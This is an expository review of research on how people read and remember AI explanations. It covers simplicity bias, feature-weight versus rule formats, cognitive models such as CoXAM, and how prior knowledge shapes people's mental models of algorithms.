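Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison trace the preference for simple explanations to a general liking for efficiency. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes their seven experiments, in which 2,820 participants compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. Some participants judged them as explanations of why the outcome happened, and others as methods for producing it. Both groups preferred the simple ways, which suggests that the preference isn't specific to explanations. When participants learned how common and reliable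 the causes were, the preference often shrank or reversed in both kinds of judgement.

*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 participants, in which people relied on simplicity more when they aimed to be accurate than when they aimed to be efficient. Those who used it judged more slowly but more accurately. This appears to contradict the finding by Sehl and her colleagues, but the two concern different kinds of efficiency. Sehl and her colleagues use the word to mean reaching a result with few causes, while the later studies concern saving effort in making a judgement, so a person could think hard and still prefer the explanation with fewer parts.

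*Inside Ockham's Razor* offers a less flattering account, in which people neglect the causes that an explanation rules out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe museum clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both faults, while worn gears cause one and a winding malfunction causes the other. In one version, each of the three problems affects 80% of clocks, independently of the others. Participants compared two explanations that stated explicitly which problems were absent:

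| Explanation | Calculation | Share of all clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-plugs, but neither of the other problems | 80% × 20% × 20% | 3.2% |
| Gears and winding, but not spring-plugs | 80% × 80% × 20% | 12.8% |

The explanation with two causes is four times as likely, because most clocks have each of these problems and the simple explanation requires two of them to be absent. On average, participants still rated the simple explanation as more probable. Among those whose answers the researchers could classify, 43% favoured it whether the problems were common or rare, as if they had ignored the absences. Only 14% switched to the two-cause explanation when the problems were common. Ignoring absences would also matter in the example of diseases A, B and C. If the explanations mean "A and neither of the others" and "B and C but not A", their probabilities are about 1.3% and 3.9%, so the pair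 is three times as likely as A alone, rather than twice.

People did better when an absent cause would have changed the result. In one scenario, a factory used exactly 4 ounces of oil. Machine A takes 4 ounces and machines B and C take 2 each, so refilling any extra machine would have changed the total. The share of participants who took account of absences rose from 16% to 34%, though 52% still ignored them. The unwarranted preference for simplicity also shrank when the researchers described an absence as something present, for example by saying that a machine was "in low-power mode" rather than "not on".

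Several of these accounts could be true at once, and the preference for simple explanations has some basis in statistics. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, found that people's choices between explanations of uncertain data match formal theories that penalise flexible explanations, which can fit random noise as easily as a real pattern. But people kept this preference even in tasks where it worked against them.

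### What a list of the top three leaves out

An AI system that uses dozens of inputs poses a different problem from the disease puzzles. The user isn't choosing between a short explanation and a long one that compete to be true. Engineers have shortened a long explanation for her, often by showing only the inputs with the largest weights. Suppose a bank's system uses 40 inputs, adds up their weights and refuses anyone whose total is above 0.60. One applicant's weights look like this:

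| Input | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|
| Missed payment last year | +0.20 |
| Short credit history | +0.15 |
| High card balance | +0.10 |
| 37 other inputs, at +0.02 each | +0.74 |
| Total | +1.19 |

If the bank shows her only the top three inputs, everything it tells her is true, but those inputs make up just 38% of the total. If she spent years removing all three problems and nothing else changed, her total would be 0.74 and the bank would refuse her again.

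The applicant could easily misread the list. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo point out that an explanation that names one cause can mean either that the other causes are absent or that the speaker is saying nothing about them. The bank means "these are the largest factors", but she may understand "these are the factors". An extra line saying that 37 smaller factors together count for more than the top three would prevent this and take only a few seconds to read. A top-three list can also hide the importance of something the applicant lacks, such as a guarantor for the loan. Given the results with the low-power machines, she might notice this more easily if the bank wrote "you are applying alone".

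Pacer and Lombrozo's work suggests another remedy, grouping inputs that share a cause. Suppose the applicant moved to the country last year. The move accounts for her short credit history and 20 of the small inputs, such as her short time at her address and in her job. Together these 21 inputs add 0.55. A list of the move, the missed payment and the card balance would still have three items but would cover 71% of the total. Engineers would have to word it carefully, because the system used the records that the move had shortened, not the move itself. An explanation that the system penalised people for moving would not be faithful.

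Researchers on AI explanations distinguish two qualities that a shortened explanation can lose. Soundness is how truthfully the explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it describes. The bank's top three is sound but incomplete. A statement that the system "mainly looks at whether you pay on time" would be unsound, because missed payments contribute only 0.20 of this applicant's 1.19.

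In a 2013 experiment, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness and completeness of explanations of a music recommender. Completeness improved people's mental models of the system more than soundness did, and people given more complete explanations were more likely to think them worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Oversimplifying can therefore make an explanation harder to use, perhaps because people have to reconcile it with what they see the system do. The study was small, and a poor song recommendation does little harm, so the results don't show how much detail a loan applicant or a controller needs. They are evidence against the assumption that cutting causes always makes an explanation easier to understand.

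## How format affects reading time and memory

Explanations that name the same causes can differ in how long they take to read and how well people remember them. The air traffic controller might learn about the storm and the crossing flight from a list of weights, an if-then rule or a sentence. With the weights she has to compare numbers, and with the rule she has to check each condition against her screen. Both tasks depend on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it.

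### What people can hold in mind while they work

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as seven unrelated digits. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who finds each group meaningful. The limit also depends on the material. In studies the paper describes, people could recall about eight digits or six words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

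People can remember more information if they silently repeat it. Chen and Cowan prevented this in an experiment reported in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, and participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a familiar pair. An air traffic controller talking to pilots by radio similarly can't repeat an explanation to herself while she speaks.

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. An explanation causes more load than its length suggests if the reader has to remember it while applying it. The controller can read the rule for the left turn in a few seconds, but to apply it from memory to the next pair of flights, she has to remember four conditions (same altitude, less than 5 miles apart, within eight minutes, storm to the right), look up the facts for each and keep track of which she has checked.

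The controller also has to remember which number goes with which condition. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and found that they made more errors as the lists grew. When they made an error, they mostly gave another word from the same list, and very rarely one that wasn't on it. Oberauer concluded that working memory limits the links between items more than the items themselves. A controller who made this kind of error would remember the numbers 5 and 8 but might swap them, looking for flights passing within 8 miles in the next 5 minutes instead of within 5 miles in the next 8 minutes.

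Psychologists disagree about why applying an explanation interferes with remembering it. In Cowan's theory, working memory relies on limited attention, which simultaneous tasks must share. The 2023 lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes data that do not fit this assumption. Experiments can avoid this dispute by directly measuring how long people take to use explanations.

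### Extra lines, new terms and repeated facts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much time different kinds of complexity add. They wrote explanations as decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, and recruited 600 online workers. The workers read that an AI system had studied the tastes of some aliens, then judged whether a recommended meal agreed with the system's rules. For example, one rule stated that an alien who was coughing or checking the news was "windy", and another gave the foods for a windy weekend. A medical version used the same logic, but the aliens had symptoms and the system recommended drugs. Because the aliens were fictional, workers could not answer from prior knowledge in either version.

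The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of items in each rule's conclusion, the number of newly defined terms such as "windy", and how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up with 900 workers. The follow-up added forward simulation and a counterfactual question, which asked whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

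Both papers report their results as regression coefficients. The researchers recorded times in seconds and subtracted each person's average, which removes the difference between fast and slow readers but keeps the unit in seconds. Each coefficient is therefore the number of seconds that one more line, item, term or repetition added, among people who answered correctly.

| One more of these | Recipes, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
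|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3.77 | 3.30 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Item in each conclusion | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 2.35 |
| Newly defined term | 8.44 | 4.60 | 5.88 | 6.04 |
| Repetition of the facts | 2.40 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.90 |

New terms added the most time in every column. Repetition added little, and its effect in 2019 was small enough to be due to chance. An extra line took about three times as long in 2018 as in 2019, so the figures are better for comparing kinds of complexity than for predicting exact reading times.

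If an engineer adds two lines and one new term to an explanation, the 2018 figures imply an extra 2 × 3.77 + 8.44 = 16.0 seconds for recipes and 2 × 3.30 + 4.60 = 11.2 seconds for medicine. The 2019 figures imply an extra 7.9 and 8.4 seconds. These sums are rough, because they combine separate experiments and defining a term takes up a line of its own. A controller with six minutes could take the extra time once, but a driver whose car has just handed back control could not.

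Accuracy changed much less than time. In 2018 it fell slightly as explanations got longer and, if anything, rose as the number of new terms increased. In 2019 none of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer on harder explanations. In pilot tests with time limits, accuracy was much lower because people preferred guessing to missing the deadline. Readers therefore spend the extra seconds shown in the table only if they have the time, and otherwise they make more mistakes.

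Both teams expected a new term to save time when it replaced a long phrase, as chunks do in memory experiments. Instead, people took 8 to 15 seconds longer when "windy" had its own definition than when the rule spelled out "coughing or checking the news". Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer one long line to two short ones, or that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. They also ask whether familiarity with the term matters. It probably does, because "windy" was a new label for these behaviors, whereas a controller may have used an abbreviation for years and can treat it as a single chunk. A display that introduces its own label, such as "type B conflict", is likely to slow down new users.

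The follow-up analysis excluded 533 of the 900 workers, mostly for failing the practice questions, which left 367. The conference version of the study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), suggests that laypeople found the rules hard because the researchers had designed them for expert users. The coefficients therefore describe people who are fairly good at logic puzzles, and many others would probably need longer.

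### A computer model of someone reading an explanation

Experiments comparing weights with rules have produced conflicting results. To find out why, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim built CoXAM, a computer model that imitates a person reading either kind of explanation (*Rules or Weights?*, 2026). Before building it, they listened to 24 students think aloud while predicting how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms.

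One explanation gave a fixed weight for each attribute, such as alcohol content. The reader multiplied each weight by the wine's value for that attribute and added up the results, and a positive total meant "Type 2". The other explanation was a decision tree, a series of questions, such as whether the alcohol content is below 11%, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

Some students given weights did rough arithmetic, while others relied on an impression of which attributes mattered and the direction of their effect. Students given the tree traced a path from the top. CoXAM can use any of these strategies. Its steps are recalling the explanation, choosing a strategy and settling on an answer.

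CoXAM stores what the person has read as chunks. A weight needs one chunk, which pairs an attribute with its number. A question in the tree needs separate chunks for the attribute, the cut-off and where each answer leads, and each verdict needs another. On this scheme, three weights take 3 chunks, while a full tree with two levels of questions takes 16 (three attributes, three cut-offs, six branches and four verdicts). The simulated person recalls the chunk with the highest activation, A, as long as it is above a certain threshold:

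A = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − m + noise

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since the person last used the chunk, and m is the number of details that don't match what she is looking for. Suppose a decision tree tests alcohol twice, with a cut-off of 11 at the top and 9.8 lower down. The reader wants the lower cut-off, which she last saw 100 seconds ago, so its activation is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. She saw the top cut-off both 100 seconds ago and 4 seconds ago, which gives ln(0.1 + 0.5), or about −0.5. Subtracting 1 for the mismatch, since this cut-off belongs to the wrong test, leaves −1.5. The top cut-off still has the higher activation, so she will recall 11 instead of 9.8 unless the noise reverses the order. Oberauer's participants made the same kind of error with words, and one of the students reported using 0.56 as a cut-off when he needed 0.72.

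To choose a strategy, CoXAM weighs the chance of being right against the time it will take:

V = U − γT

V is the value of the strategy, U is the probability that its answer will match the AI's output, T is the expected time, and γ is the penalty for each unit of time. A real reader doesn't know U and T in advance, so CoXAM includes a small neural network that learns by trial and error which strategies tend to be worth the time, starting with other datasets.

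The chosen strategy produces evidence for one answer or the other. For the arithmetic strategy, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by what the total would be if all the weights had the same sign. The controller's weights were +0.50, +0.25, +0.15 and −0.10. They add up to 0.80 out of a possible 1.00, so the strength is 0.80. If the weight for the extra flying distance had been −0.70 instead of −0.10, the total would be 0.20 out of 1.60, and the strength would be 0.125.

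CoXAM turns this evidence into an answer with a drift-diffusion process, which psychologists often use to model quick choices. The person's leaning wanders at random but drifts towards the answer that the evidence favours. She answers when her leaning reaches a boundary on either side. Two formulas give the probability of the favoured answer, P, and the average time to reach a boundary, T:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

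T = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

In these formulas, v is the strength of the evidence, a is the distance to the boundary and s² is the amount of noise. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A careful person sets the boundary further away, so that random wandering is less likely to carry her to the wrong one. With s² set to 1, the two versions of the controller's weights would give these results:

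| Evidence | Boundary | Probability of the favoured answer | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (0.80) | 1 | 83% | 0.8 |
| Clear (0.80) | 2 | 96% | 2.3 |
| Close (0.125) | 1 | 56% | 1.0 |
| Close (0.125) | 2 | 62% | 3.9 |

Doubling the boundary makes the favoured answer more likely, but the decision takes about three or four times as long. Suppose the favoured answer is correct and each unit of time lowers V by 0.05. In the clear case, the further boundary is better, with a V of 0.85 against 0.79 for the nearer one. If each unit of time lowers V by 0.20, the nearer boundary is better, at 0.67 against 0.50. In the close case, the nearer boundary is better even when each unit lowers V by only 0.05. A reader who follows this logic will put the least thought into the least clear explanations.

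CoXAM also adds one second for each item the person reads and two seconds for each calculation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues took these figures from earlier research and did not try to match people's actual response times, so the model's predictions about time are less well tested than those about accuracy. The drift-diffusion process applies only to forward simulation, because it needs a choice between two answers.

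### When weights beat rules

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 online participants, who saw weights, a decision tree or a random mixture of both. Each participant did 40 forward simulation trials and 40 counterfactual trials, for a total of about 27,000 trials across all participants. Sometimes they could see the explanation, and sometimes they had to rely on memory.

People who could see the tree of rules predicted the AI's output correctly for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. From memory, accuracy was 63.9% for both, compared with 50% for guessing. People given weights did about equally well whether they could see them or had to remember them. As a result, people working from memory were more accurate on wine with weights than with rules (72.3% against 63.9%). When people could see the explanation, they were more accurate on mushrooms with rules (78.7% against 65.6%).

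The choice of format therefore depends partly on the system being explained. The wine classifications were closer to a simple sum, which weights describe well. The mushroom classifications depended more on cut-offs and combinations, which suit a tree. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, which may have helped. Increasing the number of weights from three to six, or adding a third level of questions to the tree, made no reliable difference to accuracy.

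A tree is hard to recall partly because it takes up more chunks in memory and partly because each step depends on the one before, so someone who forgets the second question can't reach the third. With weights, a person who forgets the exact value for alcohol may still remember that more alcohol favours Type 2, which is often enough. In CoXAM's simulations, making recall harder did the least damage to the strategy that relied on such impressions.

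Giving people precise numbers can lead them to attempt calculations they do badly. In the simulations, readers who did arithmetic with the wine weights were right 48.1% of the time, while those who relied on impressions were right 73.3% of the time. The wine attributes had larger values, which made the sums harder. For the mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate than impressions, at 62.7% compared with 52.8%.

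Participants did much worse on the counterfactual task, in which they had to change one attribute to flip the AI's output. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ reliably. The task is harder because the reader has to work backwards. One student in the thinking-aloud study had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for a mushroom's height, so he divided 290 by 90 and concluded that he had to reduce the height by a little over 3. Without the weights, he found this too hard to attempt. Lage and colleagues found a similar pattern with their aliens. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong.

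Many people seem to have avoided the work by repeating a change they had made before. CoXAM estimates that participants with rules did this in about 43% of trials, although it was the least successful strategy. Even people who understood an explanation perfectly could be wrong about the AI, because both explanations were simplified copies that agreed with it on only 90% of the cases participants saw. In simulations with the wine tree in view, moving an attribute across a cut-off changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the AI's output only 33% of the time.

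CoXAM's predictions of each group's accuracy were typically off by about 2 percentage points for forward simulation and 5.5 for the counterfactual task. But the researchers had tuned it to the same participants' answers, so its predictions haven't been tested on a new group. Another 300 people had failed the comprehension questions before the study began. Those who passed were laypeople working with six attributes in a table, and nobody was relying on their answers, so the study provides little evidence about how an engineer would read a chart during an emergency.

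A small study suggests that the model's reading times may not apply to clinicians. CoXAM estimated that tracing the wine tree took 9 seconds and that forming an impression from the weights took 11. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), two clinicians with at least ten years' experience averaged 17 seconds on feature weights and over 30 seconds on AraucanaXAI, a method that explains a prediction with a decision tree. They were evaluating the explanations aloud rather than predicting outputs, and two people are too few to establish which format is faster.

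### Scores with and without a direction

In *CoAX* (2026), the same researchers compared two kinds of feature weights. Signed scores show which answer each attribute supports, while importance scores show only how strongly an attribute supports the AI's output. An importance display for the controller would give Flight 40 a score of 0.50 and the storm 0.25, without showing that both favour a left turn. It would also leave out the extra flying distance, which counts against the turn.

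The 335 participants predicted an AI's output from five attributes of a wine, a patch of forest or a person whose income the AI had estimated. The researchers then used a second cognitive model, CoAX, to infer how each person had reasoned. About 14% seemed to be answering at random. Everyone else who could see signed scores seemed to add up the scores on each side.

Participants who saw importance scores used a mixture of strategies. Between 37% and 39% guessed the missing directions and added up the scores. Others focused on the most important attributes and recalled similar cases, and 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. A few (3% to 7%) looked for patterns in the scores, as if "alcohol matters more than acidity" were a reason for one answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative scores, which left readers with no opposing evidence to weigh.

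People predicted the AI's output slightly better with signed scores than with importance scores. This comparison is not quite fair, because signed scores add up to the output and so reveal the answer, a problem that Hase and Bansal avoided. After the researchers hid the explanations, people who had practised with either kind of score still did better than those who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned something about the AI. But only 32% to 65% of those who had practised with signed scores kept adding up the influences from memory. The rest went back to looking at a few attributes that seemed important.

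The researchers also used CoAX to simulate displays with up to nine attributes. The simulated readers did better as the number of signed scores grew, presumably because adding up ready-made scores is easy. But in an experiment where real people had to do the multiplication themselves, they did worse with more numbers.

### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 online workers saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. For some workers the model used all eight facts, and for others it used only the size and number of bathrooms. Half of each group could see the model's weights, such as $350,000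 for each bathroom, and the other half saw only its predictions, making four groups. A fifth group had no model.

After rounding, the two models gave identical predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the groups had to come from the display. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

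People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw eight were the least accurate, behind even people who saw none. With eight weights, a reader has to do eight multiplications and keep a running total, which is far more than most people can do in their heads.

Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it. For ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. On average, every group with a model would have done better by accepting its predictions unchanged.

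People who could see the weights corrected a large model error less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed its cause. Both models overvalued the last apartment, which had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, because they added so much for each bathroom ($350,000 in the displayed weights). The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

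Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and their later experiments support this. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about an apartment's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The note was quick to read and, unlike the weights, directed people to the fact they needed to notice.

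## How prior knowledge shapes what people take from an explanation

People add an explanation to the mental model they already have, so the same explanation can lead them to expect different things from the system's next piece of advice. For example, three people might read that the system advised Flight 12 to turn left because of a storm. A trainee controller learns that the system takes weather into account. An experienced controller assumes that it will also keep flights out of the rough air around the storm, as she would. An engineer who knows that the system receives only rainfall data concludes that it will ignore rough air.

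What people already know also affects how useful they find an explanation. Sun had people judge factual claims with help from an AI. When a claim was new to them, they rated an explanation of the AI's verdict as more useful than no explanation. When they already knew something about the claim, the explanation made no reliable difference to their ratings, and they relied more on their own knowledge.

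*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) draws on research from the 1980s to describe three steps in forming a mental model. A person notices what the system seems to respond to, combines these observations into an idea of how it behaves, and uses that idea to predict what it will do next. If the prediction fails, the person can revise the idea and try again. But *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, points out that mental models also shape how people interpret a system's feedback. A mistaken idea can therefore affect how someone interprets the evidence against it.

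### Which algorithms people can predict

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three criteria, each of which corresponds to one of the steps.

| Criterion | Meaning | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the system's behaviour comes easily to mind | One that tells crows from ravens, for people who know little about birds |
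| Compact | People can treat the idea as a single unit, or chunk | One that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common |
| Aligned | The person and the system apply the idea in the same way | One that sorts cats from dogs but makes many mistakes |

The amount of calculation inside the system is not one of the factors this theory lists. According to the theory, people can predict what a neural network with billions of parameters will do if its task is familiar, but they may fail to predict a simple count.

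To test the theory, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants spent at least a minute studying a feed that mixed posts from the top and bottom eighths of the algorithm's ranking. They could see each post's text, date, likes, replies and views, but nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on ten practice questions but not on the 30 test questions that followed.

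Five algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, writing quality and how factual the post sounded. People predicted these with 85% accuracy on average, compared with 54% for the other 20 algorithms and 50% for guessing. Even the least predictable of the five had higher accuracy (79.6%) than the most predictable of the other 20 (61.6%).

The algorithm that ranked posts by writing quality used scores from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model whose calculations nobody could follow by hand. Participants could predict its ranking because they recognise good writing, think of it as one quality, and mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which posts were well written. Another algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. Anyone can calculate this exactly, but few people think to look at commas when they read political posts, and participants'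 accuracy in predicting this ranking was within about ten percentage points of guessing.

Participants had the most trouble working out their algorithm's rule. Those who described it correctly then got 97.5% of predictions right. But only 133 people described it correctly or nearly so, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. The others tended to fall back on what they already believed about social media. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of popularity, 44% thought it used them. When a simple idea failed in practice, some people added more factors without deciding how to combine them, which made their idea harder to disprove but of little use for prediction.

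These results suggest that an explanation could help people understand a feed that favours posts with a high share of commas. It would make the idea available to them, and the algorithm already meets the other two criteria. An explanation would probably help less with an algorithm that puts the best-written posts first among those with many likes and the worst-written first among those with few. However, participants saw only the algorithms' behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether explanations have these effects.

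The researchers also made the yes-or-no judgments themselves about whether each algorithm met each criterion. They acknowledge that real algorithms meet the criteria to varying degrees. For example, ranking by likes with some random errors counted as unaligned, but people still predicted it with slightly over 60% accuracy. All the test questions compared posts from opposite ends of the ranking, so people would probably do worse on closer pairs.

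Part of the theory is also nearly true by definition, because someone who has found the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The comma result is more informative because it shows that nearly everyone can fail to find a rule even when it is simple and exact.

### Assuming that the AI decides as you would

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people who know nothing about an AI system begin by assuming it will decide as they would. In their theory, people who see an explanation compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, then shift their prediction towards the answer whose explanation it most resembles.

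The theory covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. With two possible answers, A and B, the probability a person gives to A after seeing the map is:

P(A after the map) = P(A) × F(A) / [P(A) × F(A) + P(B) × F(B)]

F(A) = exp(−λ × (1 − s(A)))

P(A) is the probability she gave to A before she saw the map. s(A) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the map and the one she would have drawn to justify A. F(A) measures how well the map fits A, and λ sets how quickly the fit declines as similarity falls. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people are less likely to treat two things alike when the things are less similar. Bin Rawshan and colleagues use a curve of the same kind in CoAX to model which past cases a reader draws on.

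One of Yang and colleagues' images showed a toaster that the AI had labelled a quill. Suppose a person is 80% sure that the AI will say "toaster", but the map highlights a thin, feather-like shape beside it. With invented similarities and a λ of 4, the calculation would be:

| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the map | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to the map she would have drawn | 0.30 | 0.80 |
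| Fit | 0.061 | 0.449 |
| Probability × fit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Probability after the map | 35% | 65% |

The map has changed her mind, and she now correctly predicts the AI's mistake. If λ were 2, she would give "quill" a probability of only about 40% and still expect "toaster".

The same reasoning can mislead her when the AI is right for a strange reason. Suppose the AI correctly says "toaster" but its map highlights the kitchen wall, and this map has a similarity of 0.30 to her map for a toaster and 0.40 to her map for a quill. With λ back at 4, her confidence in "toaster" would fall from 80% to 73%.

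The researchers tested the theory on 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. They asked 41 people to predict which of two labels the AI had chosen, with no explanation to help them, and another 46 to do the same with saliency maps. To estimate the maps people would have drawn themselves, the researchers had other participants outline the parts of each image that mattered for one label or the other.

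Without maps, people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. Saliency maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. Accuracy fell on 33 of the 89 images. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with how well people did on each image (rank correlation 0.86). The theory did well partly because it used the first group's answers as the starting beliefs, but it fitted significantly worse when Yang and colleagues left out the comparison with people's own maps.

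The evidence for the starting assumption is less clear. The images were easy for people to identify, so someone who thought "the AI will see what I see" would give the same answers as someone who thought "AI systems are usually right". Testing images that people often misidentify could distinguish the two beliefs. The maps also partly revealed the AI's answer, so the experiment does not show that people learned to predict the AI's answers when no map is available.

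Before applying the theory to the controller's display, researchers would also have to ask controllers which facts they would cite for a left turn and for a right turn, then find a way to measure how similar those reasons are to the system's feature weights.

### What a person must know to catch a mistake

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that an explanation can show people how a model decides, but cannot improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they already have some knowledge of the task.

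Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, watched 26 people try to catch an AI's mistakes. Participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions matched an online biography. They decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI's advice and thought aloud as they decided. Half of these cases came with feature weights, and the rest came with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each labeled with both the AI's answer and the correct one. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

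| | Correct on income | Correct on profession |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With AI and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they rejected the AI's advice. Some had a strong view of the answer. For example, one participant ignored the AI's prediction because they knew that truck drivers hauling private goods can earn good money. Others disagreed with how the AI had used a fact, such as one who noticed that it had relied on the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". Others recognized the AI's limits, for instance when they saw that it had misjudged both of the similar cases.

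Prior knowledge could also make people more willing to accept the AI's answer. One participant saw the answer "professor" beside highlighted medical words, which might have seemed contradictory, but she thought of a medical professor and accepted the answer.

When the AI was wrong, feature weights made people less accurate than they had been alone. Participants with only a weak idea of the answer often looked to the weights for help, found nothing obviously wrong and followed the AI. Some said that the coloured highlights on the biographies made them think less or skip the rest of the text. Others rejected good advice because they thought a weight was slightly too high or too low. People may know that occupation affects income but not whether its weight should be 0.2 or 0.3.

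The similar cases left people freer to form their own view first. In the profession task, people who had been right alone and then saw wrong advice gave the right answer 75% of the time with similar cases and 41% with weights. The similar cases also helped people who knew little about the task. The five participants who had done worst alone, with 43.8% correct, reached 70.0% with similar cases and 52.5% with weights. The lowest scorers would probably improve somewhat on any second test, but that would not explain why they did better with similar cases than with weights.

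The explanations differed in content as well as format, however, because the similar cases included correct answers and the weights did not. Whenever the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, it was also wrong on the case in question, so those earlier errors were an unusually reliable warning. They would not be a warning in a system whose mistakes are scattered at random. The sample was also small, and most participants had experience with machine learning, so they may have been more likely than other people to suspect the AI.

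### When a familiar idea does not fit the system

When people understand a system through ideas they already have, those ideas can be wrong for it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) starts from the concepts people use to explain one another's behaviour. To explain why a man robbed a bank, for example, people might mention what he was thinking (he needed money), what led him to think it (an illness he had to pay to treat), outside circumstances (a faulty alarm) and what would otherwise have happened. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people look for the same parts in an explanation of an AI. If one is missing, people may fill it in by imagining what they would have thought in the AI's place.

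In one example, an AI classifies a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. This describes what the AI registered but omits what in the picture caused it. A reader will naturally assume that it was the cat's whiskers, but the AI might have mistaken blades of long grass for whiskers, in which case it could also call a rabbit in a meadow a carnivore. Feature weights can have the opposite gap, showing which part of the input mattered but not what the AI used it for. If they highlight the word "she", a reader may assume that the AI is responding to gender, when it is using the word to keep track of which person the sentence is about.

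For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's decisions on credit card limits. The participants usually understood what an explanation stated, but when they wanted to know something it left out, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct this. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot support their conclusion and offers another explanation that answers their question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support.

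Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives a person a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the AI do not contradict. They consider faithfulness useful for this but not strictly necessary. People can improve their mental models by asking about new cases and revising whatever is wrong. This standard is practical because people can check it without seeing inside the system, but the result depends on which cases they check.

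In an experiment by Popowski and colleagues, two participants predicted one algorithm's rankings almost perfectly despite having a false idea of how it worked. The algorithm ranked posts by how many first-person pronouns they contained, such as "I" and "we". The participants believed that it ranked posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, and their predictions were accurate because the dates happened to match the pronoun counts in the posts they saw. Their mental models were coherent but would have failed on posts from another month.

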